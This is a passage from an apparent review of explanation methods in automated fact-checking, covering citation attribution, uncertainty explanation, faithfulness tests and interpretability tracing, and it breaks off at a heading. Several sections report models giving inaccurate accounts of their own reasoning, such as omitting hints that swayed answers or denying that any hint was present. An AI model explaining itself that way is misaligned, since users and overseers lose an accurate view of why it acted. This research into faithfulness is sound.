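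In one study, researchers tested one randomly chosen passage for each of 100 political claims, and five people annotated every explanation. The models either received passages that people had selected or selected their own. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.63 with the human selection and 0.74 with its own. GPT-3.5 scored 0.52 and 0.53 respectively, and LLaMA 2 scored 0.49 in both conditions. These models are old (the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023), so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

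Checking every citation by hand would have taken too long, so Xing and colleagues used language models. With GPT-4 as the judge, only 31% of GPT-4's explanations from human-selected evidence counted as fully attributed, and 9% of those from evidence it had selected itself. An explanation needed an F1 of only 0.6 to count as fully attributed, so some of its citations could be wrong. The results also depended heavily on the judge. For the same explanations from human-selected evidence, the share was 19% with Mistral as the judge and 66% with GPT-3.5.

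Xing and colleagues conclude that human-selected evidence leads to better explanations. All six models they used as judges gave higher scores to explanations based on this evidence, but human annotators gave GPT-4's explanations lower scores when they were based on it. The researchers attribute the difference to the human test, which covered only one passage per claim. That can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4, as a judge, also scored the human selection higher on the same single passages.

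The selection step can omit relevant evidence, and no citation test would reveal the omission. GPT-4 selected an average of 75% of the passages that people had chosen, so the explanation prompt lacked, on average, a quarter of what people considered relevant. Suppose one passage reported that a grave digger had published his own list of the best films of 2007, with *No Country for Old Men* at the top. If the system dropped that passage, it could still write a refutation in which every citation was accurate, and the reader would have no way of knowing that the strongest evidence for the claim was missing.

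Models can also leave out evidence they do receive. Xing and colleagues found cases in which a model ignored the passages and wrote statements from what it had learned in training. Such a statement may be true, but readers can't check it against the evidence. The researchers point out that their test measures only whether an explanation is supported by its sources, not whether it is true.

### Explaining why the evidence leaves a model unsure

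An explanation written to justify a verdict tends to hide how close the decision was. A system could add a confidence score, but Warren and colleagues point out that confidence doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, which instead tries to explain which parts of the evidence make the model unsure.

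Suppose the film claim comes with a second, invented passage in which a local newspaper reports that the town's grave digger named the film the best of 2007. CLUE first measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for the three possible verdicts:

u = −Σ P(verdict) × log P(verdict)

If the model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.90 and the other two verdicts 0.05 each, u is 0.39. If the second passage changes the probabilities to 0.50 for "refuted", 0.40 for "supported" and 0.10 for "neutral", u rises to 0.94. u reaches its maximum, 1.10, when all three verdicts are equally likely.

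CLUE then looks for the phrases responsible by comparing the claim with each passage and the passages with each other. It takes the final-layer attention head that matters most to the answer and averages that head's attention in both directions between each pair of words. An algorithm groups strongly connected words into pairs of phrases, one from each text, and GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. In the example, "the grave digger" in the claim would disagree with "National Board of Review" in the first passage and agree with "the town's grave digger" in the second.

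The three pairs with the most attention go into a prompt. The model gives its verdict first and then explains how the agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. An optional step, steering, multiplies the attention on all words outside these pairs by 0.01 in 100 selected heads while the model writes. These steps require access to the model's attention weights but no further training. Because the pairs come from attention, the doubts about whether attention identifies the words that matter apply to CLUE too.

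Sun and colleagues tested CLUE with three language models on 600 examples from each of two fact-checking datasets, HealthVer and DRUID. The prompts included the pairs, but the explanations left most of them out. Qwen2.5-14B with steering did best on HealthVer, where its explanations mentioned 44% of the supplied pairs, compared with 28% on DRUID. Of the pairs its explanations mentioned, 53% on HealthVer and 20% on DRUID had not been supplied. OLMo-2-13B's explanations mentioned at most 23% of the supplied pairs.

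These extra pairs aren't necessarily mistakes. CLUE sometimes extracts fragments of phrases or mislabels how two phrases relate, so ignoring an extracted pair or finding a better one may improve the explanation. The twelve people who compared the explanations rated the version without steering slightly higher overall, perhaps because it included points that the extraction had missed.

The researchers also used a natural language inference model to test whether each explanation entailed the fact-checking model's verdict. Between 61% and 85% of CLUE's explanations did, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 53% to 74% for ordinary prompting. A perfect score might not be desirable, because an honest account of the two passages about the film would include good evidence on both sides, and "refuted" wouldn't clearly follow from it.

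CLUE explains only uncertainty that comes from agreement and conflict within the evidence. If the doubt comes from a missing fact, such as whether anyone else selected the film, no pair of phrases expresses the gap, so CLUE passes the model nothing about it.

### Comparisons with professional fact-checkers

Language models write fluently enough that their explanations can resemble a professional's, but the arguments are often weaker. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a research competition in automated fact-checking, reports that articles by language models "considerably lag behind" those by experts. The models' main weakness was failing to build coherent, evidence-based arguments for the verdict. One of the competition's tasks isolates this skill by giving systems the claim, the verdict and the documents an expert listed as evidence. The system only has to write an article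 that shows how the evidence leads to the verdict.

Flawed explanations and wrong verdicts tend to occur together. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, reports that 91.2% of language models' wrong verdicts came with flawed explanations, compared with 8.8% of their correct ones. Because the two figures add up to 100%, they may instead be the shares of flawed explanations that accompanied wrong and correct verdicts. On either reading, flaws were concentrated where the verdict was wrong, but some correct verdicts also had flawed explanations.

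*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) compared the reasoning in AI and expert explanations of 84 false health and science claims, each of which misrepresented a real study. An expert reviewer at the fact-checking site HealthFeedback had explained what was wrong with each claim. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B received the claim and the full study, and returned a verdict with an explanation.

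GPT-5 then divided the human and machine explanations into separate arguments. Each argument had four parts: the study's context, its findings, a premise about how the claim misuses them, and the name of the fallacy, such as hasty generalisation. A model's argument matched the reviewer's if the fallacy was the same and the other parts had similar meanings. Three language models rated the similarity from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 3 counted as similar.

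GPT-5's reasoning matched the reviewer's for 32.1% of the claims, Qwen3-32B's for 15.5% and Claude Opus 4.7's for 8.3%. These percentages include claims that the model failed to reject, which partly explains Claude's low figure. Claude returned "incorrect" in only 45% of its runs, compared with 75% for GPT-5 and 73% for Qwen3-32B.

For each GPT-5 argument that didn't match the reviewer's, Ghafoor and colleagues checked whether the study fully supported it and whether it was relevant and sufficient for the verdict. Of GPT-5's 158 arguments, 19.0% matched the reviewer's and another 62.6% were valid alternatives. The remaining 18.4% failed at least one check, even though GPT-5 had reached the right verdict in those cases.

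The low rate of matching may be due as much to variation among people as to the models. Each claim had only one expert review, so the study doesn't measure how often a second expert would have given the same argument. Jiang and colleagues found that people can choose the same label for different reasons, so two experts might not match each other well either. The validity figures also depend on language models, because the three models under test judged whether the arguments were relevant and sufficient. Because every claim misrepresented its study, the results don't show how often a model would write an equally persuasive argument against an accurate claim.

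## Whether written explanations match what the model did

Ghafoor and colleagues found that most of GPT-5's arguments against false health claims were valid, but they checked the arguments against the studies, not against GPT-5's own processing. Deleting words, the usual test for a highlight, doesn't work well for a written explanation. Researchers instead change the input and check whether the change appears in the explanation, edit the explanation and check whether the answer changes, or trace the computation inside the network.

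### Inserting a word that changes the answer

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a word or short phrase that makes the model change its answer. They then look for the inserted words in the explanation of the new answer. If none appear, they count the explanation as unfaithful because it omits something that changed the answer.

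In one of the researchers' sentence pairs, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony. The second was "A tall person in a suit", and the model answered that it neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. When the researchers added "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction". Its written explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour that explains the switch.

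Inserting "local" before "grave digger" in the film claim might change the verdict from "refuted" to "not enough information". An explanation that mentioned only the National Board of Review would then fail the test.

Atanasova and colleagues tested four versions of the language model T5 on e-SNLI and two datasets of common-sense questions. They tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs into each input, as well as phrases from a network trained to find insertions that change the answer. The table shows the T5 version that failed most often on each dataset.

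| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those with the insertion missing from the explanation | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| CoS-E | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ComVE | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

Atanasova and colleagues warn that the last column is not an overall rate of unfaithfulness, because more attempts per input could have found more failures. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text. The explanation could then correctly mention that part instead of the inserted word. The researchers expect such cases to be rare but did not test this.

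Passing the test proves little, because an explanation that repeated the whole input would mention every inserted word. Researchers still use the test, probably because it is easy to run on newer models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, uses GPT to write 20 insertions for each input.

Atanasova and colleagues' other test builds a new input from the explanation. In one example, the model predicted that a sentence about people having a chat before work didn't follow from one about people talking outside a building. Its explanation was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and the model predicted that the second sentence did follow, so the stated reason wasn't enough to produce the original answer. The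 researchers found unfaithful explanations for 8% to 10% of the e-SNLI inputs and 23% to 40% of the ComVE inputs. The e-SNLI figure is probably too low, because they could rebuild fewer than half of those inputs.

### Planting a cue to the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues that, unlike the word "blue", should not have affected the model's answer. Some prompts suggested an answer, and others included solved examples in which the right answer was always (A). The researchers then checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the cues' influence.

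*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the test with a question about whether 3! (3 factorial) is (A) 3 or (B) 6. Without a cue, the model multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 and answers (B). When the user suggests (A), the model writes that 3! = 3 and answers (A), without mentioning the suggestion. A user might also ask about the film claim and add, "I think it's supported." An unfaithful model could switch to "supported" and explain that the evidence confirms the film was selected as the best of 2007.

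Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the cue, in which case it can't be expected to report it. This matters for judging whether the omission is deceptive, but less for readers, who don't learn what changed the verdict in either case.

Turpin and colleagues' results predate reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested such models by planting hints in questions. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, summarise the result as low "reveal rates", meaning that the models seldom mentioned a hint even when it had clearly influenced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint, although one had affected their answer.

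Reasoning models may still give more faithful explanations than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. But that study used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. Its result is also compatible with Chen and colleagues', because a model can mention hints more often than its predecessors and still omit most of them.

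*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. Its experiments put a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before a question, always naming an option the model had not chosen, and count only cases where the model switches to that option. It objects to scoring those cases by searching for a mention of the professor, because a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. A hint might also lead the model to consider an argument for B that it then actually follows, so the text would describe the later steps accurately and omit only what prompted them. For the film claim, the omitted prompt could be the most important fact about the verdict.

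Planted cues can also change the reasons a model gives without changing its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues asked language models to choose the better of two summaries, one by a language model and one by older software. They showed the same summaries with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or a meaningless badge. They report that the labels and badges substantially affected the models' judgments and explanations. For cases where the verdict stayed the same, they measured how far the explanation moved towards the false label. The effect shrank when the models had to record evidence for each criterion and could not revise it before scoring. These findings are a reason for caution about studies that use language models to judge fact-checking explanations, as Xing and colleagues and Ghafoor and colleagues did.

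### Editing the chain of thought

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can edit it and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, reworded them, inserted mistakes into them, or replaced them with dots. Suppose a model writes that the National Board of Review selected the film, so the claim is refuted. A researcher could replace the Board with a grave digger and let the model continue from there. If the model still answers "refuted", the original statement may have had no effect on the verdict.

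The model may also have been able to answer without the chain of thought. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, chains of thought improved the answers only slightly. A model that ignored an inserted mistake could have been relying on the question itself, which is sensible when the chain contains an error. *Lie to Me* describes related research which found that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure, so the same model may use its chain of thought for hard sums and ignore it for easy claims.

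*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies a similar test to FM2, the fact-checking dataset built from a game. The model answers the question using only the explanation, in which some words may be blacked out. It then edits the explanation as little as possible to support the opposite answer, and answers again from the edited version. If the answer changes, the explanation contains information that can determine it. But the model had access to more than the explanation when it gave its original verdict, so that verdict may still have come from something else.

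Recent work separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well someone reading the chain of thought can follow what the model is doing. According to *Lie to Me*, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors, and model families differ sharply in this respect. The paper also cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes for itself may be more faithful than the text it shows to users. A fact-checking site that published only the final explanation might therefore leave out the more accurate account.

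### Comparing the concepts a model uses with those it cites

Tests with inserted words and planted cues show that an explanation left something out, but not what kinds of things a model tends to leave out. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, designed a method to find such patterns. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality in both versions but never gender.

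Their method treats gender, age and similar pieces of information as concepts. For each concept, a language model writes versions of the question in which only that concept changes or is missing. The researchers then measure how much the tested model's answers change:

effect of a concept = average over changed versions of Σ P′(y) × log(P′(y) / P(y))

P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is its probability after the change. Suppose a model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.90 and "supported" 0.10 for the film claim. If replacing "the grave digger" with "the National Board of Review" reverses these probabilities, the effect of that change is 1.76. If replacing "film" with "movie" changes them to 0.92 and 0.08 instead, the effect is 0.002.

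The researchers also calculate how often the explanations imply that each concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these rates. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects and omit the others.

A question from their social bias test shows how this works. A rich man and a low-income man have signed up to help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The question is who is generally incompetent, and "undetermined" is one of the options. These are the results for GPT-4o:

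| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they adjust each question's score using information from the other questions. By either calculation, GPT-4o cited the concept that barely mattered and left out the one that mattered most.

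GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and said that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. Mentioning wealth apparently made the model more cautious, perhaps because of safety training, rather than simply prejudiced against the poorer man. Its explanations omitted the effect of wealth. A fact-checking model could similarly return "not enough information" because a claim concerns a sensitive topic, but give insufficient evidence as the reason.

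Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question. The scores below include 90% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 90% probability under their statistical model.

| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
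| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. A model with a higher score can also have a worse problem. GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed the effect of safety measures.

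The medical questions are closer to fact-checking because answering them means drawing a conclusion from evidence. One question was about the long-term treatment of a young woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. In nearly all of them, it mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor might well accept such an explanation, since vital signs are sensible to mention.

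The method relies on GPT-4o to change the questions and judge which concepts the explanations cite. Matton and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes. The method also works less well for concepts that tend to occur together, because changing one may not remove its influence if the model can still infer it from the other.

### The objection that these tests measure self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests described so far measure *self-consistency* rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs to see whether what it writes in one situation fits what it does in another, but they don't examine the process inside the model.

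They mainly argue that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A separate part of the network might write explanations that mention every inserted word and predict every change of answer, yet contain nothing true about how the model reached its answers.

This objection weakens good results more than bad ones. If a faithful explanation has to be self-consistent, GPT-3.5's failure to mention gender still counts against its explanations of the nursing question. But passing all these tests would show only that a model's explanations and answers are consistent with each other.

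Parcalabescu and Frank also ran several of the tests on the same 11 openly available models and five tasks, and the results varied widely between tests. Because nobody knows how faithful any model's explanations really are, the researchers couldn't tell which test was most accurate. A model found faithful in one study might therefore fail the test used in another.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which doesn't require changing the input by hand. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two sets. If "grave digger" and "Board" contributed most to the verdict on the film claim, they should also contribute most to the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank found that chat models were more self-consistent than the versions without chat training, but found no clear relation between self-consistency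 and model size. They consider CC-SHAP a small step towards measuring faithfulness and say that it, too, measures self-consistency.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, made a similar comparison on a much larger scale, with over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two LLaMA models. For each multiple-choice question, they ranked the input words by their influence on the answer and on five explanations written afterwards. The average rank correlation was 0.11 to 0.22 when they measured influence with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with integrated gradients. The correlation also varied a lot between explanations of the same answer. On one dataset, it averaged 0.05 for the least consistent of the five and 0.32 for the most consistent. These scores were almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

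Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer their more self-consistent explanations. This raised the scores, including on other datasets, but training with one measure of influence didn't improve the scores from the other. The models had learned to write explanations that matched a particular method's results, and Neely and colleagues found with highlights that such methods often identify different words as important.

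### A traced computation and the model's account of it

The remaining option is to look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. A single neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the output, then tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

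In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So if the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, the explanation would have been faithful but incomplete, because the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

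In mental arithmetic, by contrast, Claude's explanation did not match its traced computation. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. To add 47 and 38 this way, a person adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 4 and 3 to get 8, for a total of 85. Claude's computation instead used parallel paths, which handled different parts of the calculation at the same time without waiting for a carried digit. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a news summary of the research, also reports these parallel paths.

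Claude described a correct way to add the numbers, but it was the method people use, not the one the model used. This is probably because a model's training text contains many explanations of carrying and none of the model's own internal paths. People can also give a familiar reason that wasn't the real one, as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment did. In the model's case, even the general procedure was different from the one it described.

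Tests that change the input would probably have missed this mistake. Claude's account mentions both numbers, and changing either would change the answer, so the account includes the right parts of the input. It is wrong about what happened between the input and the answer. A fact-checking explanation could likewise be right to name the grave digger and the National Board of Review but wrong that the model compared them. Highlighting the two names would avoid this mistake only because a highlight makes no claim about the comparison.

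In the addition case, the model did the sum without writing any steps. If a model writes out the columns before answering, later steps can use the earlier ones, so the written method may become part of the real computation. This case therefore counts most directly against explanations that a model writes after answering.

The addition example is also a single case from a selective method. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Their replacement model copies the original imperfectly and reuses its attention patterns without explaining them. They describe their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as estimates of how common those mechanisms are. The addition case shows that a fluent, human-style account can be wrong about the process, but not how often this happens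 when a model checks claims.

### Verifiers' own explanations against LIME and SHAP

For fact-checking, the closest comparison is by Bussotti and colleagues, who asked whether LIME and SHAP, which explain a model from the outside, identify the important evidence as well as fact-checking systems' own explanations do. They used four datasets, FEVEROUS, SciFact, FM2 and AVeriTeC, and added irrelevant evidence to each. The systems included RoBERTa, a model that learns its verdicts and justifications together, and three prompted language models (LLaMA 3.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

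Here the two methods keep the claim fixed, vary whole pieces of evidence instead of single words, and estimate each piece's contribution:

prediction ≈ intercept + sum of the contributions

Suppose the evidence for the film claim is a sentence about the National Board of Review and an irrelevant one about the cast. These are invented probabilities of "refuted":

| Evidence provided | Probability of "refuted" |
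|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Cast only | 0.32 |
| Board only | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Adding the Board sentence raises the probability by 0.58 with or without the cast sentence, so SHAP gives it a contribution of 0.58. The cast sentence contributes 0.02, and the intercept is 0.30. If a model refuted the claim only because grave diggers don't give out film awards, the intercept would be about 0.90 and both contributions close to 0. The method could therefore expose a verdict that ignores the evidence, even if the model wrote a good explanation about the Board. Bussotti and colleagues caution that the intercept also includes the model's general habits, such as a tendency to answer "refuted", so it doesn't measure the effect of the claim alone.

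They conclude that for systems suited to this kind of analysis, LIME and SHAP often identified the evidence better than the systems' own explanations. Elsewhere in the paper they call the quality comparable, so the advantage doesn't seem to be large or universal. Part of the comparison measures how well the explanations separate the evidence people had marked as relevant from the added noise, which is a form of plausibility. The stronger argument for LIME and SHAP is that they work from changes in the verdict, while a separately trained explainer can select good evidence that the fact-checker never used.

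The study leaves out AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence because none of the systems could return it. An explanation would be especially useful when evidence conflicts, since a reader needs to know why one piece outweighed another.

### Which explanations help predict a model's next answer

Another way to compare the two kinds of explanation is to put both into words and test which one better helps a reader predict the model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. A model answered the first question in each pair and explained its answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to the second question, first without the explanation and then with it.

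Some explanations came from an attribution method that changes the input and measures the effect. A template turned its results into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the evidence. The model wrote the other explanations itself, either as a chain of thought before the answer or as a justification after it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

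| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting the most important sentence helped much more than the justification the model wrote afterwards. Single words were useless, which counts against highlights that mark only one word, such as "Board". Having a language model rewrite the attribution more fluently removed most of the benefit, so readable text isn't necessarily informative.

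Chain of thought did best, but it isn't necessarily faithful. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini Llama's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the chain of thought, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which would help anyone predict that a careful model would decline to answer. The gain was 5.8 points larger when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers, and this difference may reflect something particular to Llama.

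The predictor was also a language model, so the results may not hold for people. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) has a similar limit. It found that when DeepSeek-R1 classified a text correctly, its explanation tended to mention more of the words that support the label, while its explanations of wrong answers mentioned more words that count against it. But a separate, simpler classifier had identified those words, so the pattern shows that the explanations refer to informative parts of the text, not that DeepSeek-R1 used them.

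### How much credit a written explanation deserves

Two position papers from 2026 draw different lessons from this kind of evidence. Wang (2026, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*) discusses language models that explain people's decisions rather than their own. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires evidence that the account reflects what produced the decision.

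Wang's main comparison is with a simpler system that predicts a choice and then adds a persuasive story. If that system would do equally well in an experiment, the experiment can't show that a model has explained anything. To get better evidence, researchers would state exactly what the explanation is about, such as which information a person attended to, test it by changing that information, and limit their conclusions to the people and tasks studied.

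The same reasoning applies to a model that refutes the film claim and gives a fact-checker's reason. If a researcher showed that the model had compared the grave digger with the National Board of Review, that would establish that the explanation was faithful to the model, but not that the fact-checker had reached the verdict in the same way. Wang makes this point about chains of thought, which may accurately describe a model's computation and still misdescribe a person's reasoning.

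In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call models' explanations of their own answers highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They doubt that a model has access to the process that produced its answer, since it writes the explanation in the same way as any other text. They also distrust the usual tests of faithfulness, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt or change its answer over a missing comma. A changed answer therefore doesn't always mean that the inserted word mattered. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses per question, which accounts for random variation but not for sensitivity to small changes in wording.

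Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that explanations also be judged by what people can do with them. A model could present the arguments for and against a claim and leave the verdict to a person, or put the results of a method such as LIME into plain language. They say usefulness should complement faithfulness, not replace it, because acting on an unfaithful explanation isn't safe. But they also recommend evaluating explanations as arguments, regardless of the process that produced them.

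These positions are compatible if the two uses are kept separate. A journalist who reads that the Board selected the film can judge the argument by checking the Board's list. A developer who wants to know why the system wrongly refuted another claim has no outside source to check the explanation against, and even a good argument doesn't help the developer if the model never used it.

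## Step-by-step proofs compared with attention highlights

An explanation written after a verdict may have little to do with how the system reached it. In ProoFVer, a neural network instead writes a proof first, in small labelled steps, and fixed rules then turn the labels into a verdict. Krishna and colleagues compared these proofs with attention highlights on the same claims.

### How a proof produces a verdict

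The network divides the claim into phrases, pairs each one with a phrase from the evidence, and labels the pair with a natural logic operator, which names the relation between their meanings. A finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, then reads the operators from left to right. Its states are the three verdicts, and it starts at "supported". Angeli and Manning (2014) designed the automaton in *NaturalLI* to infer common-sense facts, such as that cats have tails, from a large database of known facts.

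The table defines the six operators that ProoFVer uses. The last two columns show the automaton's next state.

| Operator | Relation | Claim phrase / evidence phrase | From "supported" | From "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Same meaning | film / movie | Supported | Refuted |
| Forward entailment | The claim phrase follows from the evidence phrase | a soccer team / a professional football club | Supported | Not enough information |
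| Reverse entailment | The evidence phrase is more general | *The Trial* / novel | Not enough information | Refuted |
| Negation | The phrases exclude each other, and one of them must apply | a short story / not a short story | Refuted | Supported |
| Alternation | The phrases exclude each other, but neither has to apply | a short story / a novel | Refuted | Not enough information |
| Independence | None of the above | feeds / attracting | Not enough information | Not enough information |

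Each step in effect replaces a phrase of the evidence with the corresponding phrase in the claim. If an animal is not a dog, it is not a poodle either, so a refuted statement stays refuted when it becomes more specific. But an animal that is not a poodle may still be a dog, so making a refuted statement more general moves the automaton to "not enough information", where it stays for the rest of the proof.

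On the film claim, the proof has four steps:

| Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Operator | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Country for Old Men | No Country for Old Men | Equivalence | Supported |
| was selected | selected | Equivalence | Supported |
| as the best of 2007 | as the best of 2007 | Equivalence | Supported |
| by the grave digger | National Board of Review | Alternation | Refuted |

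Only negation or alternation leads from "supported" to "refuted". Alternation fits the last pair because someone else could have made the selection.

This proof contains the comparison that a highlight leaves to the reader. It also shows which step depends on the assumption that the evidence identifies the only selector the claim is about, though it doesn't defend that assumption. The step is labeled alternation, which treats the two selectors as mutually exclusive. A reader who thinks that a grave digger might also have picked the film can replace that label with independence, which changes the verdict to "not enough information".

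The network has much less freedom than a system that writes ordinary sentences. It must copy all of the claim's phrases in order, and it can take evidence phrases only from the retrieved sentences. It can't write that the Board's president was once a grave digger unless the evidence contains those words. It can mark a claim phrase as having no match. It can also insert an evidence phrase to connect two sentences, which lets a proof combine several pieces of evidence in a stated order.

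### How the network learned to write proofs

Writing proofs by hand for FEVER's 145,449 training claims would have taken too long, so Krishna and colleagues generated them with rules. Software paired the phrases, and identical phrases got the equivalence label. The researchers labeled other pairs using a collection of paraphrases, a dictionary of word relations called WordNet, and a database of facts called Wikidata. For example, the films *Rashomon* and *Inception* would get the alternation label because Wikidata places them under the same category.

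These rules left some labels blank. The researchers discarded every sequence of operators that did not lead to the claim's known verdict, which left two candidates for 93.59% of the claims. They used FEVER's edit logs to choose between the two candidates.

When the researchers picked one of the remaining candidates arbitrarily instead of using the logs, ProoFVer's accuracy on FEVER's development set fell from 80.23% to 58.29%. They also trained a classifier to predict the type of edit, which would reduce the need for logs. ProoFVer reached 64.65% with 1,800 training examples for the classifier and 78.61% with 60,000.

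The method is partly circular because the verdict helped determine the relation between names in the training data. If a claim writer had swapped one name for an unrelated one, the rule assigned the alternation operator when the claim's verdict was "refuted" and the independence operator when it was "not enough information". A person would instead use the relation between the two names as a reason for the verdict.

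### Accuracy and sensitivity to the evidence

Krishna and colleagues compared ProoFVer with two neural fact-checkers that use attention. KGAT joins each evidence sentence to the claim, treats each pair as a node in a graph, and uses attention to weigh the sentences and pass information between them. CorefBERT has the same design but starts from a language model with extra training in identifying which mentions refer to the same thing. All three systems received sentences from the same retriever.

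| System | Accuracy on FEVER test claims | Accuracy on balanced claims | Verdicts changed by extra evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | 79.25% | 81.70% | 6.21% |
| CorefBERT | 75.96% | 68.49% | 10.27% |
| KGAT | 74.07% | 65.73% | 12.35% |

Schuster and colleagues wrote the balanced claims to prevent guessing from a claim's wording, so ProoFVer must have used the evidence for many of its verdicts. Proofs gave ProoFVer a large advantage on unfamiliar claims, but the other two systems nearly matched it after further training on about 700 similar examples, when all three scored between 84.94% and 85.88%.

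The last column counts the claims for which superfluous evidence changed a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". ProoFVer's verdicts were the most stable.

### Comparing the marked words

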